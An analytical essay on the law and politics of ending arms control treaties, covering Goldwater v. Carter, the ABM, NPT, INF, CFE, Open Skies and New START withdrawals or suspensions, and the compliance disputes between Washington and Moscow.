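The US Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate to approve a treaty, but has no rule on who may end one. In December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would terminate its defence treaty with Taiwan, which allowed either side to leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of Congress or the Senate, but an appeals court reversed the ruling.

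The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* in December 1979 without hearing argument and without a majority for any one reason. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not decide. Lewis Powell thought it was premature, because Congress had not formally opposed the president. William Brennan alone would have upheld Carter's action. The decision left presidents free in practice to end treaties by themselves, though it did not establish that they have the legal power to do so.

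Congress has since tried to slow withdrawals. A defence law of December 2019 required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without doing so, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. In December 2023 Congress went further and barred the president from leaving NATO's founding treaty without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress.

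Harriman told Gromyko that senators would not accept the 1963 test ban without a withdrawal clause, yet later presidents used such clauses without asking the Senate.

Russian law looks stricter. Under Article 37 of its 1995 law on international treaties, the body that approved a treaty must also approve ending it, so ending a treaty that parliament ratified by federal law requires another federal law. In an urgent case the president may suspend such a treaty alone, but must immediately inform both chambers and send a bill to the lower house, the Duma. If the Duma rejects the bill, Russia has to resume the treaty. This rule would restrain a president if the Duma were willing to defy him, but it has not restrained Vladimir Putin.

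### The United States leaves the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States was withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. The United States followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure in full, sending diplomatic notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, on 13 June 2002.

The reasons were weaker. In the note, much of which Evans reproduces, the United States first pointed out that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia had become cooperative. It then said that several states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. It concluded that these events were a direct threat to the country and jeopardised its supreme interests.

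According to Evans, the American lawyer Emily Penney thinks the end of the Cold War was an extraordinary event when it happened, but not a good-faith reason to withdraw a decade later. She has more sympathy for the argument about new threats. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown that some groups would kill Americans on a huge scale. But the hijackers had used no missiles, and Penney (2002) records in *Is That Legal?* that Russian officials pointed this out when Washington cited the attacks as a reason to build missile defences.

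Christer Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, a chapter for SIPRI, found none of the American reasons persuasive. Ahlström has also doubted that the spread of missiles fell within the subject matter of a treaty about defences. Evans replies convincingly that a treaty limiting defences against long-range missiles has a great deal to do with who possesses them. The stronger complaint is that the note was vague about new threats. The United States did not specify which states, groups or missiles it meant, so other governments could not check the claim.

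No government challenged the withdrawal on legal grounds. Russia showed its displeasure by abandoning START II, a 1993 agreement that had never entered into force. Thirty-two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, led by Dennis Kucinich, sued Bush for acting without Congress, and a federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002.

The ABM case shows how little the duty of good faith requires. The United States was open about withdrawing to build a defence that the treaty prohibited. If good faith means only sincerity, as Joyner suggests, the United States probably met the standard, even if its argument for leaving was weak.

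### North Korea counts to three months

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, after the IAEA had asked to inspect undeclared sites in the country. On 11 June, one day before the three-month notice period ended, it announced that it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. On 10 January 2003, it lifted the suspension and said that it would be out of the treaty the next day, since by its own count only one day of the notice period remained.

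The treaty sets the notice period at "three months", and North Korea also counted in months. Nielsen and Simpson describe the period as 90 days. On that reading it ended on 10 June 1993, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day too late. Bunn and Timerbaev count 89 days of notice before the suspension, which would put it within the 90 days, but the dates give 91.

It is harder to say whether a state can pause its notice period and resume it years later. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect, but does not mention pausing one. If North Korea could pause its notice, any NPT member could do the same after 91 days and then be able to withdraw at any later time with one day's warning. The other members would lose the time that the notice period is meant to give them.

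If the 1993 notice lapsed, the announcement of January 2003 could count as a new one. Three months from 10 January ended on 10 April 2003, which Asada gives as the date of North Korea's exit, and Joyner agrees. On a stricter reading, North Korea never gave proper notice and is still a member. April 2003 is the best answer, because the other members get their full three months' notice and a defective letter does not keep a state in the treaty indefinitely.

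North Korea's reasons for withdrawing were weak. In 1993 it complained about Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and accused the IAEA's inspectors of bias. In 2003 it added that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was threatening a pre-emptive attack. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the 2003 complaints do not count, because North Korea was relying on its 1993 notice. They also point out that Team Spirit was a regular event and that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991.

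Bunn and Timerbaev are less convincing when they say that the alleged bias of inspectors did not relate to the subject matter of the NPT. The treaty requires inspections, so a complaint about inspectors' bias does relate to its subject matter. The weakness in North Korea's case is that it never explained how a request to inspect two more sites endangered its supreme interests.

Other governments mostly avoided ruling on whether North Korea had met the requirements for withdrawal. In April 1993 the United States, Britain and Russia questioned whether its reasons amounted to extraordinary events related to the treaty. The Security Council then asked North Korea to reconsider, but China would not agree to anything stronger. In 2003 China and Russia again preferred negotiations, and the Council acted only after North Korea had tested nuclear weapons. In 2009 it demanded that North Korea "retract"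 its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty "at an early date". Evans takes the request to return as a sign that the Council accepted that North Korea had left. The demand to retract suggests instead that North Korea could still take back its withdrawal.

Ahlström distinguishes the United States, which left the ABM Treaty before doing what it prohibited, from North Korea, which invoked the NPT's withdrawal clause after breaking its obligations. The clause itself makes no such distinction. At the 2005 review conference, several governments proposed ways to give the distinction practical effect. The European Union wanted nuclear equipment that a state had acquired as a member to stay under inspection after it left, and Japan wanted the conference to reaffirm that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. The conference agreed on none of these proposals.

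## How did accusations end the treaty on intermediate-range missiles?

The INF Treaty, which entered into force in June 1988, banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. It did not cover missiles fired from ships, submarines or aircraft. By 1991 Washington and Moscow had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American, according to NATO's fact sheet *The INF Treaty* (2019). They inspected each other's missile sites for 13 years after the treaty entered into force.

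The inspections ended in May 2001. In 2008 Russia began testing a cruise missile at Kapustin Yar, a range in the west of the country, and the United States gradually concluded that the missile violated the treaty. It complained privately in 2013, accused Russia publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a background report for the US Congress, gives the fullest account of those years.

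### Two kinds of test

American officials did not explain publicly what they thought Russia had done until the end of November 2018, when Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, briefed reporters. His office published his opening statement as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. According to Coats, Russia probably began developing the 9M729 in secret by the mid-2000s. It first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances "well over 500 kilometers", then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances under 500 kilometres, and finished the flight tests by 2015. Coats said Russia probably expected its work on other, legal cruise missiles at the same site to provide cover.

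Neither set of tests necessarily looked like a violation. The treaty allowed a country to test naval and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land only if it did not intend to base them there, and satellite images could not show its intentions. The flights from the mobile launcher stayed within the range limit.

If Russia also fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, it evidently meant to base it on land, so the exception did not cover the long flights. The short flights did not exempt the missile, because the treaty measures a cruise missile's range by how far it can fly on its fuel. According to the Reagan Library's text of the treaty, the ban also covers every missile of the same type and every launcher of a type that has ever held or fired one. Washington therefore demanded that Russia destroy its missiles and launchers, not just stop the tests.

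The exception also explains part of the American delay. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known about the cruise missile tests since 2008. She said officials had not assumed the tests were illegal, because Russia could have been developing a missile for ships or aircraft, and had learned only later in the series that the missile was for use on land. Some members of Congress suspected another motive and asked whether the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010. The administration first briefed Congress about the tests in late 2011, which fits either explanation.

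### A complaint without a name

In May 2013 President Obama's national security adviser, Thomas Donilon, raised the matter with Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council. Gottemoeller raised it at the same time with Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister. These details come from VOA's *Russia Falsely Claims the U.S. Never Presented Evidence of INF Treaty Violation*, a fact check by the American government's broadcaster. Russia denied any violation in June and again in November, and said that it considered the case closed. (NATO dates the first American complaint to July 2014, but that was when the accusation became public.)

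In its annual report on arms control compliance, published in July 2014, the State Department said Russia had violated the ban on possessing, producing or flight-testing a land-based cruise missile of the forbidden range, but it did not identify the missile or give any evidence. Obama also wrote to President Putin to propose talks. Russia's Foreign Ministry replied, "Absolutely no proof has been provided", according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. Officials from both countries met that September, and the State Department reported afterwards that Russia had not eased its concerns.

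The United States says it gave Russia more information over the next three years, including the Russian designation of the launch vehicle's chassis, the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates and history of the tests. It also said that the missile was neither the R-500, a shorter-range cruise missile that experts had suspected, nor the RS-26, a ballistic missile. But it did not formally name the missile or explain the nature of the violation. Podvig and Woolf consider it virtually certain that Russia could work out which missile the United States meant. Because the missile had not been named, however, Russia could keep saying that it did not understand the charge.

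After the treaty ended, Patrushev claimed that the Americans had never presented any evidence. VOA calls this false, and the list of information that Washington handed over supports VOA. But coordinates and company names only identify a missile, and do not prove that it flew too far or that the missile on the fixed launcher was the same as the one on the truck. Podvig and Woolf believe that the United States had convincing evidence of this, which it showed to some NATO allies but never to Russia or the public.

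Either government could have called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, but the commission had not met since 2000. The United States called a meeting for 15 and 16 November 2016, three and a half years after its first complaint, and delegates from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also attended. Each side listed its concerns, but they settled nothing. Press reports had already claimed that Russia was building more of the missiles than it needed for tests. In March 2017 General Paul Selva, the second-ranking officer in the American armed forces, confirmed to Congress that Russia had deployed them.

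Christopher Ford, a White House official, identified the missile as the 9M729 in a speech on 29 November 2017, according to *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington. Ten days later Ryabkov acknowledged the missile existed but said it could not fly beyond the treaty's limit. For four years Russia had said it did not know which missile the Americans meant, but now it disputed their claim about the missile's range.

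On 8 December 2017, the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, the Trump administration announced a plan to bring Russia back into compliance. It offered more talks, put trade restrictions on two Russian organisations involved in the programme and began research on an American land-based missile. The research was legal because the treaty banned producing and flight-testing such missiles, but not designing them. The commission met again in Geneva from 12 to 14 December. The delegates agreed that the treaty remained important, but Russia still denied the violation.

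### Russia's three counter-charges

Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty. In 2014 its Foreign Ministry complained about American target missiles, armed drones and plans to install Mk-41 launchers in Poland and Romania. In *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member, quotes the statement and responds to each charge. He points out that accusing the United States did not answer the charge against Russia, and suggests that Russia made its complaints public only because the United States had made its own public. But Podvig and Woolf note that Russia had raised the target missiles and the drones as early as 2000 and 2001, so it did not invent those two charges to defend the 9M729.

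The target missiles are rockets that the United States launches to test its missile defences. Some used motors from the Minuteman II, a retired long-range missile, and one, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russia argued that a land-based rocket with these characteristics was in effect an intermediate-range missile. It also claimed that the United States might have used guidance parts from the Pershing missiles it had dismantled under the treaty.

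The American reply relied on an exception for research rockets. Article VII let each side launch them if it used them only to test other objects and if their stages differed from those of the missiles the treaty listed as banned. The Minuteman was not on that list. Each side could have up to 35 launchers for research rockets, all fixed, above ground and at declared sites. Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, told Congress in December 2014 that the treaty explicitly allowed older booster stages as targets. The target missiles had never carried warheads, and the treaty let each side remove and reuse guidance systems before destroying a missile. The reply was strong, but somebody would still have had to check that each launch met the conditions.

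The charge about drones had more support in the treaty's wording. The treaty defines a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and bans those launched from land to deliver weapons over the forbidden distances. Some American armed drones can fly that far. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in 2019 that the United States had been in breach since it began testing combat drones in 1999.

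McKeon replied that drones are "two-way, reusable systems" and that the treaty did not restrict them. The Congressional Research Service adds that a drone takes off and lands like an aircraft, and that it carries weapons but is not itself one. It also suggests that a drone may not count as unmanned because a pilot on the ground controls it, but this argument is weak, since nobody is on board. The treaty's definition does not say that a cruise missile must be destroyed in use. But the treaty measures range from "the point of launch to the point of impact", which suits a missile but not an aircraft that flies home. On balance the American reading is better, though the drafters could have prevented the dispute by adding a clause.

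The complaint about the Mk-41 launchers mattered most to Russia. The Mk-41 is a set of vertical launch tubes that American warships use to fire defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States installed a version on land in Romania, where a missile defence site became operational in May 2016, and planned another in Poland. Russia argued that if the launcher could fire Tomahawks at sea, it could also fire them on land, where the treaty would ban them.

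The United States answered that the treaty banned a launcher only if it, or another of its type, had held, fired or been tested with a ground-launched missile. The Mk-41 had fired Tomahawks only from ships, so those launches did not count. The State Department also said that the launcher in Romania shared some structural parts with the naval one but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to launch a Tomahawk.

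The Congressional Research Service thought the legal answer fit the treaty's text but called the definitions "somewhat circular". A missile is ground-launched if it comes from a ground-based launcher, and a launcher counts if it has fired a ground-launched missile. The service also doubted that the technical answer would persuade Moscow. The INF Treaty had no equivalent of START's rule on visible differences between similar weapons. Russian officials could not see the software in a launcher in Romania, and American officials could not tell from the outside how far a 9M729 would fly, so each government was asking the other to take its word.

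### Sixty days

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, blaming Russia's violation and China's absence from it. Less than a year earlier, his administration had called the treaty a pillar of international security. European governments, whose countries would be within range of any new Russian missiles, asked for more time. At a NATO meeting in Brussels on 4 December, allies led by Germany pressed Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, to give diplomacy a last chance, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018). Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. In return, the allies formally endorsed the American finding.

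NATO had taken more than four years to reach that position. In September 2014 it only called on Russia to preserve the treaty. In July 2018 its leaders said that the 9M729 raised "serious concerns", and that October its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, called a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment". The December statement said without qualification that the missile "violates the INF Treaty". NATO's endorsement carries some weight, because the United States had shown evidence to several of these governments, and some of them were reluctant to see the treaty end. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, still supported the treaty in January 2019 but also said that Russia should destroy the missile. But these governments were allies of the United States, which had made the accusation, and they agreed to the finding as part of a bargain over timing.

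American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly beyond the limit if the United States would demonstrate that the Mk-41 launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused. Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that an inspection could not "confirm the distance that missile can travel" and that Russia had to destroy the weapon verifiably. Thompson was right that inspecting a missile does not reveal its range, and even a flight test proves little if the side launching a cruise missile can bring it down early. But the offer would also have let Russia examine the launchers, and the United States apparently made no counter-offer. In October 2020, more than a year after the treaty ended, Putin proposed a similar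 exchange, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

Eight days after the Geneva meeting, Russia displayed the 9M729's launch container and launcher at a military theme park outside Moscow. Just over 20 foreign military officials came, none from a NATO country, SpaceWar reported. Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, gave the most detailed Russian defence in the dispute. In TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*, he described the 9M729 as a modernised version of an older missile, the 9M728, with a more powerful warhead and a more accurate guidance system. He said these changes made it longer and heavier and cut its range by ten kilometres, to 480. He also said the factory loaded the fuel and troops could not add any. The new launcher carried four missiles and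 the older one two, according to TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*.

Matveyevsky also said that Russia had launched 100 missiles of various types from Kapustin Yar between 2008 and 2014. He said all the surface-to-surface missiles had stayed below the treaty's limit except for strategic missiles, which Russia had reported to the United States beforehand. The INF Treaty did not cover strategic missiles, which fly further than 5,500 kilometres, so VOA is wrong to treat the exception as an accidental confession.

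It is unclear whether Matveyevsky's total included missiles for ships. In October 2014 a Russian press report quoted a defence ministry source as saying that Russia had tested a naval cruise missile to a range of 2,600 kilometres from a "ground-based platform" the year before, but the source did not say where. If Russia tested naval missiles at Kapustin Yar, Matveyevsky must have left them out, and he could have left out the disputed fixed-launcher tests in the same way. Two months before Matveyevsky gave his total, Coats had complained that Russia refused to answer questions about those fixed-launcher tests.

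The display did not change the American position. On 1 February, the White House said that Russia had wasted its 60 days, and that only the complete and verifiable destruction of the missiles, launchers and associated equipment could save the treaty. On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Putin suspended Russia's participation the same day. He ordered work on a land-based version of the Kalibr, a naval cruise missile, and on other new land-based missiles, according to *Russia's game of shadows around the INF* (2019), from the Polish research institute OSW.

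NATO's defence ministers were still urging Russia to comply at the end of June. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and Pompeo said the United States would not "remain party to a treaty that is deliberately violated by Russia", according to CSIS.

### Why the talks failed

Secrecy about the evidence did real damage. Podvig and Woolf call the American approach "piecemeal and opaque" and contrast it with the Krasnoyarsk dispute, in which both governments at least agreed on where the radar stood. The Diplomat (2018) suggests that the Obama administration may have held back partly because its case was less straightforward than people assumed. That case depended on linking two sets of tests, and no single flight proved the violation. Evelyn Farkas, a former Pentagon official, told VOA that Russia's demands for proof were "a cynical ploy" to make the United States reveal its sources.

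Russia's own engineers knew whether the missile on the fixed launcher was the 9M729. Withholding American intelligence therefore cannot explain the Russian denials, unless the officials who made them did not know the facts. Withholding it did make the accusation harder for everyone else to judge. Even in 2019, much of the State Department's published case was circumstantial. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, that year's compliance report cited Russia's earlier complaints about the treaty, its general secrecy and its failure to explain the fixed-launcher tests.

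Podvig and Woolf also blame the treaty's "rather vague" definition of a cruise missile's range, which assumes that the missile flies "in its standard design mode". The treaty's articles do not explain that phrase or say whether the fuel tank must be full. Russia may have been trying to use this gap when it raised factory fuelling, since a missile with a half-empty tank might technically comply. Range also varies with altitude and route, so observers cannot calculate it from one flight alone.

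For ballistic missiles, the treaty defined range as the longest distance a missile had flown, a clearer test but one that was easy to get round. Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in 2012, which made it a strategic missile outside the treaty, and then flew it twice over only about 2,050 kilometres. Some analysts called this a violation, but the United States never did. The American negotiator Maynard Glitman had told the Senate in 1988 that a single flight beyond 5,500 kilometres would take a missile out of the treaty.

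The definition of range was probably not decisive in the case of the 9M729. The United States said that the missile had flown well over 500 kilometres, not that it had calculated such a range from a shorter flight. If the 9M729 flew that far, it broke the treaty on any reading of the definition. The American case therefore depended on whether the missile that flew that far was the 9M729 or a different one, and a more precise definition would not have settled that.

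They might not have learned this from the treaty's inspections either. Inspectors counted missiles and equipment at places the two governments had listed, and could not go anywhere else. The permanent monitors in Russia stood at the gate of the Votkinsk plant, which made ballistic missiles, while the 9M729 came from Novator, a design bureau in Yekaterinburg. The negotiators had set up inspections to make sure existing missiles were destroyed. To settle the dispute over the 9M729, inspectors would have needed the right to examine new missiles, compare them with the ones Russia tested from fixed launchers and perhaps measure their fuel tanks.

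Using the commission earlier might have helped the two sides share technical data privately. Podvig and Woolf think the long delay hindered discussion, and Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025), in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, judge that the commission "proved ultimately ineffective" in dealing with the alleged violations. But American and Russian experts also met four times outside the commission, in 2014, 2015, 2018 and 2019, and those meetings failed too. In Podvig and Woolf's account, the Obama administration would discuss a solution only if Russia first admitted the violation, even as an accident. Russia refused, which left the delegates little to negotiate about.

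Both governments also had doubts about keeping the treaty. In 2007 Russia's former defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, that Russia wanted to leave so that it could deploy missiles "to counter Iran, Pakistan, and China". Putin threatened that year to withdraw over American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. The two governments jointly proposed at the United Nations that other countries join the ban, but none did. Russia could have withdrawn lawfully with six months' notice. Coats believed that it stayed in to keep the United States bound by the treaty while it built the missile in secret. His explanation is plausible but hard to verify from public evidence.

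American doubts about the treaty grew later and also involved China. In February 2019 the White House said that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles with ranges the treaty banned. It still presented Russian compliance as enough to save the treaty, but Moscow did not believe it. Ryabkov said in January 2019 that Washington had privately called its decision to leave final, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, in Effort to Defuse U.S. Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile*. If so, Russia had little reason to scrap a missile during the 60 days.

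The Trump administration was willing to leave because of China, but that does not explain the six years of dispute. The Obama administration wanted to keep the treaty and made no progress either. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". Russia nevertheless kept deploying the missile, which suggests that it valued the weapon more than the treaty.

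## How did the Conventional Forces, Open Skies and New START treaties end?

A government can suspend a treaty instead of withdrawing from it. Russia suspended the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty for almost 16 years before withdrawing, and it suspended New START without ever withdrawing. The United States and Russia both left the Open Skies Treaty through the treaty's withdrawal procedure, a year apart.

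### Conventional forces

The CFE Treaty of 1990 gave NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact equal limits on five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals, including 20,000 tanks each. Members destroyed tens of thousands of weapons to meet the limits, exchanged data every year and inspected each other's bases. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and by 2004 all six of its former members other than the Soviet Union had joined NATO, but the treaty still counted them on the eastern side.

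The members of the Conventional Forces treaty signed a revised version in Istanbul in November 1999, which replaced the limits on blocs with limits on countries. Russia also promised at Istanbul to pull troops out of Georgia and Moldova. The revised treaty needed every member's ratification, and the NATO members refused to ratify until Russia kept its promises. Russia ratified in 2004 and argued that the promises were not part of the treaty. It closed its main bases in Georgia, but its troops stayed in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova.

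President Putin threatened in April 2007 to suspend Russia's participation in the Conventional Forces in Europe treaty, and an emergency conference in Vienna that June failed to satisfy him. On 14 July he signed the decree suspending it. Russia's grounds included the enlargement of NATO, the failure of NATO members to ratify the revised treaty, American plans for bases in Bulgaria and Romania, and the Baltic states' joining NATO without joining the treaty. Russia also wanted to end the "flank" limits, which restricted the forces it could keep in parts of its own territory. The Duma approved the suspension by 418 votes to none.

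The Conventional Forces treaty had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension. Russia applied the 150-day notice period for withdrawal to a suspension, and on 12 December 2007 it stopped supplying data and accepting inspectors.

Russia had a fair complaint about the treaty's limits, which made little sense once six countries had changed sides. Its complaint about NATO enlargement was weaker, because Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had already joined when Russia signed the revised treaty. The NATO governments held up that useful revision over a dispute about Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, but they were defending a principle in the original treaty, which forbade a member to station forces in another member's territory without its agreement.

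NATO members regretted Russia's suspension of the treaty but did not suspend it themselves. For almost four years they kept sending Russia their data and requesting inspections, which Russia refused. In November 2011 the United States and its NATO allies in the treaty stopped carrying out their obligations to Russia, and Georgia and Moldova did the same. They kept exchanging data with the other parties and offered to resume their obligations to Russia if it resumed its own.

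In May 2023, when Finland had just joined NATO and Sweden was applying, Putin asked parliament to end Russia's membership of the Conventional Forces treaty. Russia gave notice on 9 June and left on 7 November. That day NATO announced that its members in the treaty would suspend it for as long as necessary. The United States, whose suspension took effect a month later, argued that Russia's exit and its war on Ukraine had fundamentally changed the circumstances on which the treaty rested. The treaty formally remains in force.

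### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over one another's territory at short notice. The country being flown over could put its own officials on board, and any member could buy copies of the photographs taken. The treaty entered into force in 2002, and its members had flown more than 1,500 missions by the time the United States left.

The longest dispute under the Open Skies treaty was over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited observation flights over it to 500 kilometres, complaining that a Polish aircraft had flown back and forth there long enough to disrupt civil aviation. The treaty set a maximum distance for flights from each airfield, and the United States said Russia could not add a lower limit for one region. Russia did not deny the restriction but said it was lawful, so the two governments agreed on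 the facts, which they never did about the 9M729 missile.

A second restriction grew out of the 2008 war in Georgia. The Open Skies Treaty barred observation aircraft from flying within ten kilometres of the border of any country that had not joined it. Russia had recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states, so it kept flights ten kilometres from its border with them. Almost every other government regards both regions as part of Georgia, which was a member of the treaty. In 2012 Georgia closed its territory to Russian flights. The dispute over Georgia's rights later held up the yearly allocation of flights, and none took place in 2018.

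The United States responded with its own restrictions. From January 2018 it limited Russian flights over Hawaii to 900 kilometres and stopped letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air bases. Russia complained about both measures. It also protested in September 2018, when the American delegation refused to certify the digital camera on a new Russian aircraft. The United States reversed that decision within days. A year later Russia turned down an American and Canadian request to fly over a large military exercise.

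Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited these disputes when he announced the American withdrawal on 21 May 2020. He also said Russia had named an airfield in Crimea, which it had seized from Ukraine, as a refuelling stop for Open Skies flights to get other governments to accept its claim. FAS's *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised that year's American report on other countries' treaty compliance for offering little evidence. That criticism does not apply to the limit on flights over Kaliningrad, because Russia admitted imposing it.

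Pompeo said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance, which made the six-month notice period a kind of ultimatum. Ten European governments, including France and Germany, said they shared some of the American concerns and regretted the decision. The members held the conference that the treaty requires after such a notice, but it did not change the US decision, and the United States left on 22 November 2020.

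Russia then asked the remaining members for written guarantees that they would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States, and that it could still fly over American bases in Europe. They replied that the treaty already covered these matters. On 15 January 2021, five days before Joe Biden became president, Russia said that it would begin to leave. It waited until 18 June to give formal notice, after the Biden administration had told it that the United States would not return, and left that December. Russia's reason was plausible, because the United States might still see Russian territory through its allies' flights, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States.

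### Converted tubes and bombers

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not, according to the treaty text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Both governments had to meet all three limits by 5 February 2018, and both announced that they had. Russia then disputed the American total.

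The United States had reached the limit of 800 launchers and bombers partly by altering weapons instead of scrapping them. The navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, 56 in all. The air force converted 41 B-52H bombers so that they could carry only conventional weapons. The United States also classed four missile silos as training silos. The treaty let both sides remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it, provided that it could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. The converting country had to exhibit the first example of each type, and the other could inspect.

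Russian officials said that American crews could reverse these changes and that Russian inspectors could not confirm otherwise. They counted the United States as 101 over the limit of 800. The United States replied that it had followed the agreed procedures and that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible.

This was a dispute over an engineering standard, like the one about the RS-24 missile that the START commission settled with red paint. Both sides agreed on which tubes and aircraft the Americans had altered. The military stakes were modest, because the United States kept well under the warhead limit and an extra tube matters little without a missile to put in it. The two delegations discussed the complaint for years in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission without settling it.

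The complaint was still unresolved when New START came up for renewal. The treaty was to last ten years, and its members could extend it once, by up to five years. The first Trump administration tried to bring China into the talks but ran out of time. Johnson's law-journal article *Sealing Pandora's Box* recounts that Presidents Biden and Putin agreed on the full five years and completed the extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. The extension did not amend the rules on conversion.

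### Inspections stop

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and together they had made more than 300 by early 2020. They then agreed to stop inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In the summer of 2022 the United States proposed resuming them. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, replied on 8 August that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspectors, citing a passage in the treaty's protocol about exceptional circumstances. It said that American inspectors could reach Russia but Russian inspectors could not reach the United States, because Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and made visas hard to get. American officials denied that anything prevented Russian inspectors from coming.

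The two governments arranged for the commission to meet in Cairo at the end of November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting the day before. On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with New START, because it had refused inspections and failed to meet in the commission. Faulkner noted at the time, in *US accuses Russia of non-compliance with major nuclear arms control treaty*, that the department did not say Russia had exceeded the limit on warheads. The last figures the two sides exchanged, for September 2022, gave Russia 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States 1,420.

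### Suspension and countermeasures

Putin announced the suspension of New START in a speech to parliament on 21 February 2023. He said the West wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, had helped Ukraine attack Russia's nuclear bomber bases, and was now asking to inspect those same bases. Parliament passed a suspension law within days, and Russia formally notified the United States on 28 February. The law lets the president decide when to resume participation. FAS's *The Aftermath* lists Putin's conditions for resuming: the United States would have to end its support for Ukraine, and France and Britain would have to join arms control talks.

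Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry. But it promised to stay within the treaty's limits until February 2026 and to keep warning the United States of missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement requires.

In response, the United States stopped sending its half-yearly data in March 2023, after Russia confirmed that it would send none. In May it published its own totals of 1,419 deployed warheads and 662 deployed missiles and bombers and urged Russia to do the same, but Russia did not. In June it stopped notifying Russia of the movements and condition of its missiles and launchers. The Biden administration called the March and June measures lawful and reversible, and said that it too would respect the treaty's limits and continue to give notice of launches.

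The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid and maintained that Russia was still bound by the treaty. This suited its aim of keeping the limits in place. It could instead have declared a material breach and ended the treaty, as it had with the INF Treaty four years earlier. Its position was slightly awkward because it was withholding the same data it accused Russia of violating the treaty by withholding, and had to defend doing so as a countermeasure.

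### Was the suspension lawful?

Johnson notes that New START allows a party to withdraw but has no provision for suspension. To suspend the treaty, Russia therefore had to rely on the general law of treaties. Without American consent, it needed either a material breach by the United States or a fundamental change of circumstances. Russia has claimed both at various times, and Johnson reports that it relies partly on changed circumstances.

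The converted submarine tubes and bombers were Russia's best evidence of a breach. If the conversions did not count, the United States had exceeded one of the treaty's three central limits by 101, which would surely be a serious breach. But Russia had known about the conversions since 2018 and still agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot rely on a breach if, knowing the facts, it has agreed that the treaty should continue. Russia could answer that it never accepted the conversions and that the breach continued after 2021. That is arguable, but it does not explain why Russia tolerated the breach in 2021 but not two years later.

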